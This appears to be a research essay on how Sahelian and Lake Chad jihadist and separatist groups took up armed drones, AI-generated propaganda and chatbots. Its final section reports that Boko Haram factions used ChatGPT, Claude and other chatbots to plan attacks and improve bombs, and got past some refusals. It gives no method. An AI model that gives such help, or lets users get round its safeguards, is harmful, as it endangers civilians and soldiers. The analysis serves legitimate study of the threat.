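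The extent of the help since then is disputed. Noude summarises a CNN report of 12 September 2026 that about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA. Two of them said they trained fighters and helped run operations but did not fight on the front line, and one claimed to have contributed to the capture of Kidal. The FLA denies that Ukrainians took any direct part in its operations. On 2 November, Ukraine's foreign ministry firmly rejected accusations of supporting illegal armed groups in the Sahel. In June, Karen Allen of the Institute for Security Studies had written on allAfrica that both African armies and armed groups appeared to be acquiring Ukrainian know-how.

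No source ties JNIM directly to this training. Reuters could not establish whether the group had benefited from it through its alliance with the FLA. Milnes and Lyammouri had already raised the possibility of a transfer through Colonel Ghulam but could not confirm any direct coordination. If skills passed to JNIM, they did not prevent its plateau.

Ramadane also said that his unit first used kamikaze drones at Tinzaouaten in July 2024. That would mean the separatists used them nine months before JNIM did, but Lyammouri and Milnes describe the drone use at Tinzaouaten as basic. The movement's earlier statements did not mention kamikaze drones there, and it has good reason to make its most famous victory look technically advanced.

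### Gao and Kidal

On 11 March 2026 the FLA launched about 25 drones in two waves at Camp Firhoun Ag Alinsar, a base at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes consider it the first use of a drone swarm by an armed group in the region. A Russian air-defence system at the camp reportedly shot down 12 drones, most of the first wave, but failed against the second. These numbers come largely from a journalist with good contacts and from pro-Russian channels. A commercial satellite image of the airport showed no major damage the next day, and the Malian army also reported no major damage.

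The attack therefore showed a new ability but had little visible effect. A satellite image cannot rule out casualties or damage to small equipment, and the army had reason to play down both, but a destroyed aircraft or hangar would probably have been visible. The FLA may have valued the message to its enemies and supporters more than the damage.

The word "swarm" also overstates what the FLA did. The study uses it to mean a large coordinated launch, and 18 pilots flew the drones. The American and NATO definitions require drones that communicate with each other and act autonomously. ADF had earlier described AI-coordinated swarms as still out of reach for extremists, and the Gao attack did not change that. ADF also reports that terrorist groups have used AI-guided drones that find their own targets, but it names no group or attack.

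Six weeks later, on 25 and 26 April, the FLA and JNIM attacked cities across Mali. Lyammouri and Milnes found confirmed drone use at Kidal and signs of it at Bamako, Sévaré, Mopti and Gao. The FLA captured an intact control station for the army's Turkish drones at the Kidal site it had struck the previous October. Its footage of the battle showed only four drone strikes, which Lyammouri and Milnes consider few for an operation of that size. There may have been more, because the FLA chose what to publish.

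The drones' contribution to the capture of the city is hard to isolate. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, attributes the capture mainly to simultaneous attacks on several fronts, which overstretched Malian and Russian forces. Drones also did not enable the alliance to keep Kidal, which the army and Africa Corps retook in October.

### ISWAP's combined attacks

ISWAP has used armed drones less often than JNIM or the FLA, and usually as one part of a ground assault. It first used drones against Cameroonian forces in March 2025, at Wulgo, near the Cameroonian border. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a joint operation with Boko Haram, which would be surprising given the war between ISWAP and JAS. In late October 2025, ISWAP attacked Dikwa, Gajibo, Mafa and Katarko at the same time, with drones in support. Five soldiers died and a base burned, but the troops drove the attackers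 off and killed 50 of them, according to ADF.

In December 2025 three ISWAP drones took part in an attack on a battalion headquarters, and in January 2026 the group attacked the army base at Sabon Gari with drones and ground fighters. Noude describes a similar attack on a base in Borno on 29 January, probably the same one. Nsaibia knew of only one ISWAP drone attack that had hit civilians, which killed two herders in northern Cameroon in June 2025.

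ACLED's count of ISWAP drone attacks rose from ten in early February 2026 to 15 in mid-November. Five more attacks in nine months is a slow pace for a group that, according to a November 2026 report by Taiwo Adebayo of the Institute for Security Studies, had set up its own production. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) summarises the report as finding that ISWAP has gone from looting drones to making them "on a commercial scale" in its workshops. The account on allAfrica describes only workshops on Lake Chad islands that make explosives and adapt commercial drones. Both could be true of the same workshops, but the difference matters because a group that adapts bought drones still depends on smugglers, whereas one that builds its own needs only parts.

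Adebayo based the report on interviews with defectors, insurgent informants and security insiders. Such sources can describe a workshop but are less reliable on how much it produces. If ISWAP does make drones in large numbers, either it must be using most of them for scouting, keeping them in reserve or losing them in training, or ACLED must be missing many attacks.

### The assault on Niamey airport

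ISSP started later, and the date of its first drone attack is uncertain. The Institute for Security Studies reported in July 2025 that the group first used kamikaze drones on 25 May 2025, against an army position at Eknewan in Niger, near the border with Mali. The attack killed 64 soldiers, but the institute did not say how many the drones killed. Lyammouri and Milnes instead date the group's "confirmed operational debut" to the assault on Niamey on 28 and 29 January 2026.

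In that assault, ISSP fighters rode into Niger's capital on motorcycles and reached the international airport and the neighbouring Air Base 101, which houses most of the country's military aircraft. Satellite images confirmed damage to at least three hangars. An ammunition depot and at least one helicopter caught fire, and the attackers damaged two civilian airliners. Nsaibia told Al Jazeera that the attack was unprecedented for a group that usually fought in the countryside with basic weapons.

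It is unclear whether any drone struck anything in the Niamey attack. According to Serwat, some reports attributed the damage to mortars and rocket-propelled grenades, while others described explosives delivered by drone. He wrote that if ISSP had used a drone, it was the group's first use of an armed one in Niger. Al Jazeera, drawing on the group's videos, described fighters breaking into the drone hangars with mortars and grenades. Lyammouri and Milnes acknowledge that drones may only have been used for scouting, but they list Niamey among the sites where attackers' drones reached their target.

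The two claims of a first use are compatible if Eknewan is the first reported attack and Niamey the first that these analysts accepted. Lyammouri and Milnes cite the article that names Eknewan, though for a different point, so they probably knew of the claim and did not consider it confirmed. Serwat's comment does not mention it. If Eknewan was the first attack, ISSP began using armed drones 20 months after JNIM and five months after ISWAP. If Niamey was the first, the lags are 28 and 13 months. If neither attack involved an armed drone, both lags are longer. The only secure conclusion is that there is less evidence for ISSP's use of armed drones than for that of any of the other three groups.

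ISSP may also have had help from ISWAP. The Islamic State's video of the assault shows fighters speaking Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad, and Serwat suggests that experienced ISWAP drone operators may have supported the attack. ISWAP later decided to send ISSP 100 fighters, which shows that its leaders were willing to lend people, but not that any of them were in Niamey. Such help is still plausible, because Lyammouri and Milnes judge that ISSP's drone use started at a higher level than ISWAP's had. They also find that the time between one group adopting a drone capability and another doing so has shrunk to as little as two months.

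JNIM attacked the same airport in June 2026, the second jihadist assault on it that year, according to the Observatorio Internacional de Estudios sobre Terrorismo (2026), a Spanish research group.

### Stock, skill and preparation time

These groups have together demonstrated every advanced tactic in the study but use none of them on a large scale, so Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones limits them. Ukraine, by comparison, produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. Obtaining drones in such quantities takes an industry or a state sponsor, and Lyammouri and Milnes say the groups have neither.

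The evidence fits this view reasonably well. JNIM prefers a method that preserves its drones, and the FLA had carried out only one mass attack by July 2026. ADF notes that ISWAP reportedly acquired 35 drones, a tiny stock for a group at war with several armies. But having too few pilots could equally explain the small number of attacks. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the small number of strikes at Kidal partly to a shortage of operators, which is a limit on skill as much as on stock. They also found that pilots improved between 2024 and 2025, when the share they rated as basic fell from 71 to 43 per cent. This suggests that a lack of skill had been holding the groups back and that their skill was still improving.

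Cost alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. The authors estimate that the FLA used up about 180 drones in training for Gao, in addition to the 25 it launched. Corey-Boulet and colleagues give a price of a few hundred dollars each, at which 205 drones would cost perhaps $60,000 to $100,000. Allen gives a retail price of just under $5,000 for a popular Chinese camera drone, which would bring the total to about $1 million. Delivery may be harder, though large shipments do travel. The 181 drones seized at Ouagadougou airport would have matched the estimated training stock, though their buyer is unknown.

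The preparation times are also estimates. Lyammouri and Milnes worked backwards from each attack, using Ukrainian figures for training hours, drones lost in practice and support staff, adjusted for ten conditions such as heat, dust and access to flight simulators. They estimated that JNIM took about fourteen months to prepare its first coordinated cross-border assault with drones and ground fighters, in June 2025, compared with three months for its first attack, so preparations for the assault would have begun around April 2024. For the FLA's attack on Gao, they estimated 8,600 hours of training and a team of about 54, including the 18 pilots, and that preparations may have started as early as July 2024.

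The method assigns more training time to more complicated attacks, so the increase from three months to fourteen does not show that JNIM took longer each time. Three months also looks too short compared with the ten months that the separatists described and ISWAP's year or more of trials. It may be a fair estimate of the work involved, but groups that must find drones, instructors and a safe place to practise seem to need longer. Foreign instructors could shorten the process, as the Ukrainian course lasted only 30 days.

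The study's warning that defenders who plan from recorded attacks are eighteen months behind depends on the same estimates. It could be right, but confirming it would require captured training records or detailed testimony from former drone operators.

### The lack of counter-drone defences

Governments have done little to stop these drones. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used dedicated counter-drone equipment, such as jammers or interceptors, in only ten of the 245 cases. In another 18 cases, soldiers or aircraft fired conventional weapons at the drones, and five of these engagements ended in a confirmed shootdown. A full air-defence system engaged the attackers in only one case, at Gao, and that system was Russian. Lyammouri and Milnes found no sign that any counter-drone system responded at Niamey, at Kidal in October 2025 or April 2026, or at Air Base 401 in Tahoua, Niger.

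Ten is probably an undercount. A drone that loses its signal and crashes in the bush before reaching a base may go unrecorded, and armies do not always announce what equipment they have. By the end of 2025, ACLED had separately recorded at least five JNIM drones that crashed or were intercepted. Even if defenders had succeeded several times as often, most attacks would still have gone unopposed.

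A simulation of attacks on bases, mines, pipelines and towns estimated what better equipment would achieve. An integrated system of detectors and interceptors reduced expected losses by between 48 and 89 per cent, depending on the site. This result could not be tested against real attacks, because almost none of the sites in the dataset had such equipment. The simulation also suggests that the main danger to soldiers is combined assaults by drones and ground fighters, rather than drones alone. These assaults made up 16 per cent of simulated attacks on military bases but caused 65 per cent of the casualties, and equipment that stops the drones does not stop the fighters. The results for mines and pipelines are even more speculative, because no drone strike on a mine in the Sahel had been documented by July 2026.

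Nigeria and the multinational force around Lake Chad have responded with handheld jammers and radar training, but slow procurement was still holding them back, according to allAfrica's summary of Adebayo's report. Mali's foreign minister, Abdoulaye Diop, said at an arms fair in Bamako on 9 November 2026 that his army's ability to adapt to drone attacks had become "a critical issue".

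## AI-generated propaganda, 2023 to 2026

JNIM issued its first known AI-generated propaganda in June 2026, nearly three years after its first drone attack and more than two years after Islamic State supporters began circulating AI-made videos. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, requires no smuggling, spare parts or flying practice, so the obstacles that slowed the spread of armed drones cannot explain the delay.

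### The Islamic State and al-Qaeda

Klepper (2025), in *Making nightmares into reality*, reported for the Associated Press that militant groups began using AI as soon as programs such as ChatGPT became widely available. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Tech Against Terrorism reported that by the end of 2023, a group that gives technical advice to Islamic State sympathisers had issued an Arabic guide to using generative AI securely.

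In March 2024 an Islamic State affiliate killed nearly 140 people at a concert hall in Russia, and within days AI-made recruitment videos were circulating widely. That May, The Washington Post described one series, News Harvest, which imitated a television news bulletin and used AI-generated presenters to report on Islamic State operations. SITE Intelligence Group, a firm that tracks extremist media, also found that the Islamic State had used AI to translate messages quickly into several languages and to make deepfakes of its leaders' voices reciting scripture.

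Late in 2025, members of the US House of Representatives were told at a hearing that both the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had run workshops teaching supporters to use AI. Klepper gives no dates, places or attendance for the workshops, and nothing links them to West Africa. Marcus Fowler, a former CIA officer who now runs a cybersecurity firm, told him that the groups still regarded the more sophisticated uses as "aspirational". Fowler's remark is more persuasive because his business gives him more reason to exaggerate the threat than to play it down.

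### The Timbuktu Institute's study

Most of what outsiders know about AI propaganda in the Malian war comes from *Algorithms at War*, which the Timbuktu Institute, a research centre in Dakar, published on 9 September 2026. A team led by the institute's director, Bakary Sambe, compared JNIM, the FLA, Mali's military government and Russia's Africa Corps. For the two armed groups, the researchers checked posters and TikTok videos for flaws that AI image and video generators tend to leave. For Russia, they drew heavily on earlier investigations by technology companies and European governments.

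The two most detailed summaries of the study, one in the Senegalese newspaper Sud Quotidien and the other in Fall's *Un rapport du Timbuktu Institute documente l'usage différencié de l'IA générative*, describe individual cases but don't give the number of posts the team examined or how it chose them. Such cases can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. The study's ranking of the four parties, with Russia first and JNIM last, is a qualitative judgement.

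The ranking also depends on how easily each party's AI use can be detected. Researchers who look for flaws will catch careless fakes but can mistake a good synthetic image for a photograph, and a script drafted by a chatbot leaves no trace. JNIM could be using AI for drafting, subtitles or editing without the researchers noticing. Russian operations are easier to document because the providers of hosted models have searched for Russian accounts. Sambe told the French broadcaster RFI, in an interview on allAfrica, that the Africa Corps case was the best documented in the study. That may be partly why it also looks the most advanced.

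### JNIM's posters

JNIM's media wing, al-Zallaqa, published the AI-generated posters to advertise its videos of the attacks of 25 April 2026. The videos were genuine. According to Sud Quotidien, the posters showed fighters in combat, but buildings merged into vegetation, background details dissolved into blotches and surfaces looked unnaturally smooth. Nobody has reported how many people saw them. Because al-Zallaqa published the posters itself, responsibility for them is much clearer than for the study's other examples.

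The study describes JNIM as being in a phase of limited experimentation, which seems right given how modest the posters are. CapIvoire's *Mali : JNIM, FLA, Russie… l'IA ouvre une nouvelle guerre de l'information* (2026), a news article about the study, also carried an AI-assisted illustration, labelled as such. JNIM's designers had adopted a tool that newsrooms were already using for the same purpose.

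Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came out in August 2022, so JNIM's adoption lag was at most three years and ten months. The lag was at most two years and three months if counted from the Islamic State videos of March 2024. No published account names the program that JNIM used, so the posters are not evidence that the group has run an open-weight model.

### Azzghim and the separatist accounts

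The best-known synthetic character in the war is Azzghim, a supposed Tuareg fighter who denounces Africa Corps on TikTok. The researchers studied several of his videos and found unnatural hair and body movements, oddly shaped fingers, suspicious cuts, strange colouring and inconsistent sound. Another account features a teenage boy whose still images show similar signs.

Sud Quotidien concludes that Azzghim does not exist. Fall more cautiously calls the flaws typical of AI-generated or AI-manipulated material, which leaves open the possibility that someone altered footage of a real person. TikTok's filters and compression can also distort hair, colour and sound, but they would not normally change the shape of a hand.

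One account with 207,000 followers only reposts and remixes Azzghim's videos. That is a large following for a movement from the thinly populated north of Mali, but it is weak evidence of support because followers may live abroad, be curious or be fake. Several accounts that repost one another can also make a small group look large.

It is also uncertain how far the FLA itself is involved. allAfrica's *Le Timbuktu Institute analyse l'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans la guerre informationnelle* (2026) attributes the accounts to members or supporters and calls them unofficial. Nothing published shows that the leadership commissioned Azzghim, and none of the reports dates his first appearance. If sympathisers created him, the FLA has not adopted generative AI the way it adopted drones, with its own unit and training.

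The researchers argue that such characters humanise the movement, can address particular audiences and protect its members, because nobody can arrest or interrogate an invented fighter. The protection is only partial, since someone runs the account from a phone that a network can locate and under a login that TikTok can trace.

### Mali's government and Russia

Accounts that support the military government reach more people. One on TikTok has more than 436,000 followers and publishes AI-generated content celebrating the Malian army and Africa Corps. Its video of the army recapturing Kidal after the April attacks had drawn 4.7 million views by the time the study came out, but the army did not retake the city until October.

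According to Sud Quotidien, an individual in Bamako runs this account, which the study treats as representative of an "intensive production phenomenon" of pro-government content. The study also attributes a "state-level, professionalised and systematic adoption of generative AI" to Mali's authorities and Africa Corps in general. An account run by one person is weak evidence of adoption by the state. The study separates the FLA from its online supporters, and it should make the same distinction for the government unless there is evidence that officials pay or direct the account's owner. Evidence of official AI use is clearer in surveillance. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a consultant for Mali's security authorities used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, to build a system that compiles dossiers from mobile operators' data.

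The evidence for Russian propaganda is stronger because several institutions investigated it separately. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta identified a Russian operation aimed at audiences in sub-Saharan Africa that used OpenAI's models to create images and write comments and articles in English and French. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, later worked with the British Foreign Office and the European Union's diplomatic service to expose a network they called AI-Freak. African Initiative, a Russian outlet that serves as Africa Corps' media arm, ran the network, which used fake news sites filled with AI-generated content.

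The Russian content is broad and often has little to do with Mali. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with an obvious interest in the subject, summarises more recent OpenAI findings about articles written with ChatGPT, which praised Russia, attacked Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Donald Trump, and took up local grievances such as court cases involving British soldiers in Kenya. Sambe counts 19 Russian disinformation campaigns in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2018. The count starts several years before ChatGPT, so Russia was adding AI to existing disinformation campaigns.

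According to Sambe, after the fighting in Kidal, Russian paramilitaries used deepfakes and coordinated campaigns to avoid appearing defeated, and used AI to promote claims that France and Ukraine had equipped the attackers. The claim about Ukraine had some basis, since the FLA's spokesman later admitted that Ukrainians had trained the separatists in 2023. Fact-checkers who look only for synthetic images will miss propaganda that uses AI to spread a partly true story.

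Technology companies have reported little comparable activity by the Sahelian groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals among those responsible for its cases. It does not list jihadist groups, but the company included only the most notable cases, so it would have left out a few posters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that people who misuse its models typically combine them with ordinary websites and social media accounts, both of which Russia already had before it had AI.

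An armed group does not need state backing to use generative AI heavily. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan already use it widely, one of the first documented cases of an armed group doing so in any war. The group began as a government paramilitary and has far more money than JNIM, which fits the Timbuktu Institute's view that resources shape how each party uses the technology.

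### Why strong media teams may gain little

JNIM's most effective propaganda relies on real footage. Video from inside a captured camp proves that its fighters got in, which a synthetic version could not do. Africanews' *Malian Jihadist* (2026) reports that the group released a video of its 25 April attack on the army camp and airport at Sévaré. Malians already knew about the attacks, so they could believe the video without trusting al-Zallaqa. If JNIM mixed invented scenes into such videos, it would give the army an easy reason to dismiss the genuine ones.

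JNIM's propaganda also depends on particular men. Garofalo's *JNIM Beyond the Battlefield* (2026) analyses a 31-minute interview that al-Zallaqa released with Abu Mahmoud, whom it presented as the leader of JNIM's branch in Burkina Faso. He talks about ethnicity, foreign aid, repression and humanitarian organisations, and Garofalo thinks the aim was to present JNIM as an alternative authority entitled to explain the war. An invented character could read the same script, but could not settle disputes or send men to collect taxes. Crisis Group's *Le Jnim et le dilemme de l'expansion au-delà du Sahel* (2026) finds that the territories where JNIM administers justice and collects taxes are central to its messaging, and image generators cannot supply those territories.

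AI-generated propaganda also competes online with human propagandists. Atlantic Council's *How to push back against Mali's propagandists?* (2026) describes Mali's information space as dominated by "videomen", livestreamers who present misinformation themselves. They have followings and recognisable voices, and already produce a great deal of material very cheaply.

The risk to credibility is harder to judge. Groups that publish synthetic voices teach their followers that a voice can be faked, which makes it easier for an enemy to forge an order or a surrender. JNIM is exposed to this because its Bambara-speaking spokesman, Abu Hudheifa al-Bambari, issues messages outside al-Zallaqa's channels, so followers have no official copy to compare them with. Yet the Islamic State made deepfakes of its own leaders, so somebody there thought the risk acceptable. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious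 AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. That result concerns news articles from a propaganda outlet, and it is unknown whether it would hold for an organisation whose followers must believe that their preacher is real.

### Translation and volume

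Translation is the more plausible gain for JNIM. Sambe estimates that AI could let the group produce recruitment messages in about 15 Sahelian languages, including Fulani, Bambara, Wolof and Tamasheq, and tailor them to different listeners, for instance by appealing to young Fulani's pastoral pride. Dubbing would reach people who cannot read. This is a forecast, since the institute found no JNIM translation made with AI.

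The forecast also overstates the shortage of propaganda in local languages. Sud Quotidien writes that translation would reach populations that jihadist discourse has so far excluded, and Fall makes a similar point about propaganda written in classical Arabic. But Sahelian groups were already circulating audio and video in local languages on WhatsApp in 2020, and al-Bambari has addressed southern Malians in Bambara since 2025. AI would help most with languages in which JNIM has no fluent preacher, but AI often handles these languages worst, because training text and recordings are scarce in many African languages. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the same scarcity weakens defences against propaganda. An automated filter that understands little Tamasheq will also miss propaganda badly translated into it.

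Producing more material helps a group less when its audience is mostly offline. Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Surveys in 38 African countries found radio was still the most widely used source of news. Online material could still influence people who are offline, because journalists, teachers and religious leaders are among those who use the internet. A radio presenter who repeats a fabricated claim passes it on without the distorted hands or blurred background that might have shown it was fake.

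High volume suits operations that need many different voices, such as fake comments and invented supporters. In experiments that Schroeder and colleagues cite, small open-weight models on ordinary computers cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voice of an invented person. Nobody has yet tested these models in a real campaign. The finding matters more for the networks around the FLA or the government than for JNIM, because JNIM can report real attacks almost every day.

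### Effects on recruitment

There is no published evidence that AI-made propaganda has recruited anyone to a Sahelian or Lake Chad group. Sambe predicts that jihadism will soon "recruit person by person", with messages fitted to each target, and the study raises the possibility of recruitment chatbots for JNIM. Sud Quotidien and Fall both say that the Islamic State already has such chatbots, but give no number of users or recruits. Klepper reports that violent groups in the Middle East used fake images of the Israel-Hamas war to find new members, but does not say how many joined or whether the images persuaded them. Views and followers are not evidence of recruitment either, because the video with the largest audience in the Timbuktu Institute's study supported the army.

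Research on recruitment in the region suggests that any effect of AI-generated propaganda on it would be small for now. Crisis Group finds that in the coastal states JNIM begins with discreet preaching and attacks security forces only later. In *The Smartphone Connects in Violent Conflicts*, de Bruijn and Sangaré (2026) conclude from ethnographic research on Mali that the effect of digital participation in the war "is not direct" and depends on social and political contexts. They also find a direct relationship between digital communication and the promotion of polarised religious and ethnic choices that feed violence, so a small effect on recruitment would not make the material harmless.

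Propaganda can do that kind of harm without fabrication. Early in 2012, pictures said to show the bodies of Malian soldiers killed at Aguelhoc, in the north, spread by phone and on Facebook before anyone had authenticated them. Diallo (2026) uses the episode in *Mali. L'influence prospère d'abord sur les humiliations* to argue that propaganda in Mali succeeds because it builds on a series of real defeats and shared frustrations, and that algorithms and foreign powers alone do not explain its success.

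## Chatbots in military operations: what former Boko Haram members reported, 2023 to 2026

Former members of both Boko Haram factions say commanders began using AI before JNIM's posters appeared, and for far more practical purposes. By 2024, they say, commanders were asking chatbots for help with planning attacks, fixing weapons and making bombs. Nearly everything outsiders know about this comes from one study, *God has helped us, and so will AI*, by Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy at the University of Cambridge published it on 10 July 2026.

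Earlier assessments described more limited use of AI. In June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, found "little sophistication" in how African armed groups used it, and its example from Lake Chad was ISWAP using AI to edit videos and written messages. That October, Mustapha listed recruitment, radicalisation and coordination as uses. According to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), analysts had mostly relied on what armed groups left in internet forums and Telegram groups. Questions typed into a chatbot do not appear in either place, so Juelich was asking about activity that earlier analysts could not see.

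### The interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-eastern Nigeria with 27 former members of the two factions, according to *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* in HSToday, an American homeland security magazine. She averaged about two interviews per person, so she could ask many of them follow-up questions. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

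*Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (Foucher, 2024) notes how little field research there was, although researchers had been able to interview former associates in all four Lake Chad countries for years. Foucher credited local colleagues for his own access. Juelich told France 24 that she had worked on the group for almost a decade, including for her doctoral thesis, *Turbulence and Stability* (2024), on civilians who cooperate with the insurgents. Even so, she had to build a great deal of trust before people would talk about AI. The 27 are therefore people who were willing to confide in one researcher, and they should not be treated as a cross-section of either faction.

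News accounts disagree about when the interviews with former Boko Haram members took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24 dates the last of them to mid-2025. Chow (2026) wrote in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, published in July 2026, that they took place "over the past year". The New York Times used the same words in an article quoted on the blog skybrian. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026.

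The earlier dates probably refer to the events that the former members described, not to the interviews. An AFP interview with Juelich, published as eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, reports that the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, with one man able to speak about 2025. Small Wars Journal gives those same years for the interviews. Similarly, France 24 dates the last interview to mid-2025, while Chow gives that date for the latest use of AI. If the earlier dates do refer to the events, Juelich did her interviews between about the middle of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the testimony ends in mid-2025 at the latest. It therefore doesn't cover what the factions have done with the much stronger models released since.

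### Foreign trainers and AI units

Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign operatives held repeated in-person training sessions between 2023 and 2025. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. A former commander remembered seeing dozens of men around a big screen, instructors the fighters called "the white guys", and, for the first time, OpenAI's logo. He was unsure whether the workshop took place in 2023 or 2024.

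The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and gave help afterwards. Islamic State operatives also taught online and provided paid subscriptions, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. JAS, which is at war with ISWAP, got its training through different jihadist contacts.

The UN found that Islamic State drone trainers came to the area in late 2024. This shows that the network was sending instructors there in the period the former members describe, but it does not confirm that anyone taught the use of chatbots. Juelich argues that knowledge of AI now spreads between armed groups in the same ways that weapons skills and battlefield tactics long have.

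Both factions then created AI units, which had five to 20 members each, according to ASIS International. The factions staffed them with trusted men from senior operational and technical jobs, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, excerpted from the news outlet The New Humanitarian. The units questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command, and trained commanders. They also managed accounts on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

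Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. They sent questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who passed back the answers. This restriction is plausible, since these organisations have threatened people with death for owning an unauthorised phone. It also limits who can give useful evidence. A former foot soldier might know that an instruction was supposed to have come from AI, but not whether the chatbot had suggested it or his commander had thought of it and credited the chatbot to give it more authority.

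If the former members' reports are right, ISWAP went from first using chatbots to using them almost routinely in about two years. It had its own staff and training, though some of its chatbot accounts still came from abroad. If the first training session took place in 2023, ISWAP adopted chatbots at most 13 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the commander's workshop was the first and he attended it at the very end of 2024, the lag was at most 25 months. By comparison, camera drones had been on sale for more than ten years when ISWAP made its first well-documented armed attack with them.

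Part of the reason is that a chatbot needs little equipment. ISWAP already had a satellite router and vehicles with internet access. A 500-word answer is about three kilobytes, which even the old 60-kilobit router could deliver in under a second, although the web page around it might have taken minutes to load. The trainers also saved the group most of the work of finding out what the tools could do.

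Juelich expects that similar training has reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the Islamic State passes technical skills between its provinces. That would include ISSP, to which ISWAP has already agreed to send fighters. This is reasonable, but all 27 interviewees came from the Lake Chad factions, so their accounts can do little to confirm it. None of the coverage of the study reports that ISSP, JNIM or the FLA have used chatbots in the fighting.

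### What commanders asked for

The former members named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They described using them before, during and after operations. The requests fell into a few broad kinds:

- planning attacks and deciding how many men to send
- identifying captured weapons and finding faults in them
- designing and improving explosive devices
- logistics, vehicles and keeping operations secret
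- reviewing an attack afterwards to see what had gone wrong

Some also said that they had used AI to improve armed drones.

One former fighter said that 60 of 200 men died in an attack, and that the group later learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. A former JAS commander said a chatbot had helped make the group's bombs more powerful. Another man told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

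Chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives, military information and attack planning. The former members described these refusals as manageable, and Juelich concluded that trained users had got past some of the safeguards. Much of what the units asked would not have triggered a refusal, because civilians ask the same questions, such as how to repair a vehicle.

The reported uses were all conventional. Some former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons. That attitude is worrying, but it is not evidence that either faction had a programme, the materials or a plausible plan.

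### The motorcycles and the trench

The study's most widely repeated episode involved no dangerous knowledge. Defensive trenches stopped ISWAP fighters who were attacking a Nigerian military base on motorcycles. "We saw in a movie how motorcycles can jump over bridges," a former member said, and the group used AI to learn how to do it. *Incident 1624* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that 18 fighters reportedly died in training and eight mastered the jump. The former member said the fighters were able to cross the trenches in the next attack.

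More than two men died for every one who learned to jump a motorcycle. Whatever the chatbot contributed, the group still went through the trial and error that Juelich's other interviewee said AI could replace. The group got the idea from a film and learned the skill through practice, and anyone with an internet connection can also find videos of motorcycle jumps.

AFP's reporter called requests like this one "not necessarily nefarious", and Juelich said requests about explosives were a different matter. Nothing in the question itself gives a safeguard grounds for refusal, so to stop such a request, a provider would have to know who was asking.

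The database's editors provisionally date the successful assault to 25 November 2024, because a Nigerian news report describes ISWAP fighters crossing trenches on motorcycles that day at Kukawa, in Borno State. The match is plausible and would confirm that the fighters crossed trenches. But the report does not mention AI, and if it describes the same battle, eight trained riders did not win it, since in the headline the state governor praises the military for a "decisive defeat" of the attackers.

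Press coverage has made the trench story look better supported than it is. *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says* (Ndagi) and *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* (Arise News) both retell the New York Times article, which was based on an advance copy of Juelich's paper.

### How reliable the testimony is

The interviewees were recalling events from one to three years earlier, and people usually forget dates before they forget scenes. The commander who could picture the OpenAI logo could not say in which year he saw it. His account is therefore decent evidence that a workshop took place but poor evidence of when. The start date of the adoption lag is known, but its end date depends on memories like his.

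Former members also have reasons to exaggerate. A man who says he was chosen for special training with foreign experts makes himself seem more important, and anyone who wants a researcher's attention knows that AI attracts it. But former members depend on the authorities for their freedom and their future, and admitting to work on bigger bombs is unlikely to win leniency. Several of the details also embarrass the group, and people are unlikely to boast about losing 60 men in one attack or 18 of their own in motorcycle practice.

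Juelich was right to look for commanders and specialists, because she needed people who knew about the AI units and the factions kept ordinary fighters away from the tools. But the testimony of people chosen for their knowledge cannot be used to estimate how common chatbot use was across the factions' many units, which are spread over islands, forest and mountains. Most commanders may have consulted chatbots weekly, or a favoured few may have done so occasionally.

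Researchers often reach former members through the state. For a different study, RESOLVE Network (2022) interviewed 13 people at Operation Safe Corridor, a Nigerian programme set up in 2016 for former members whom military intelligence considers "low risk". This screening limits whom researchers can meet there, and probably excludes many of the commanders and bomb specialists who know most about AI.

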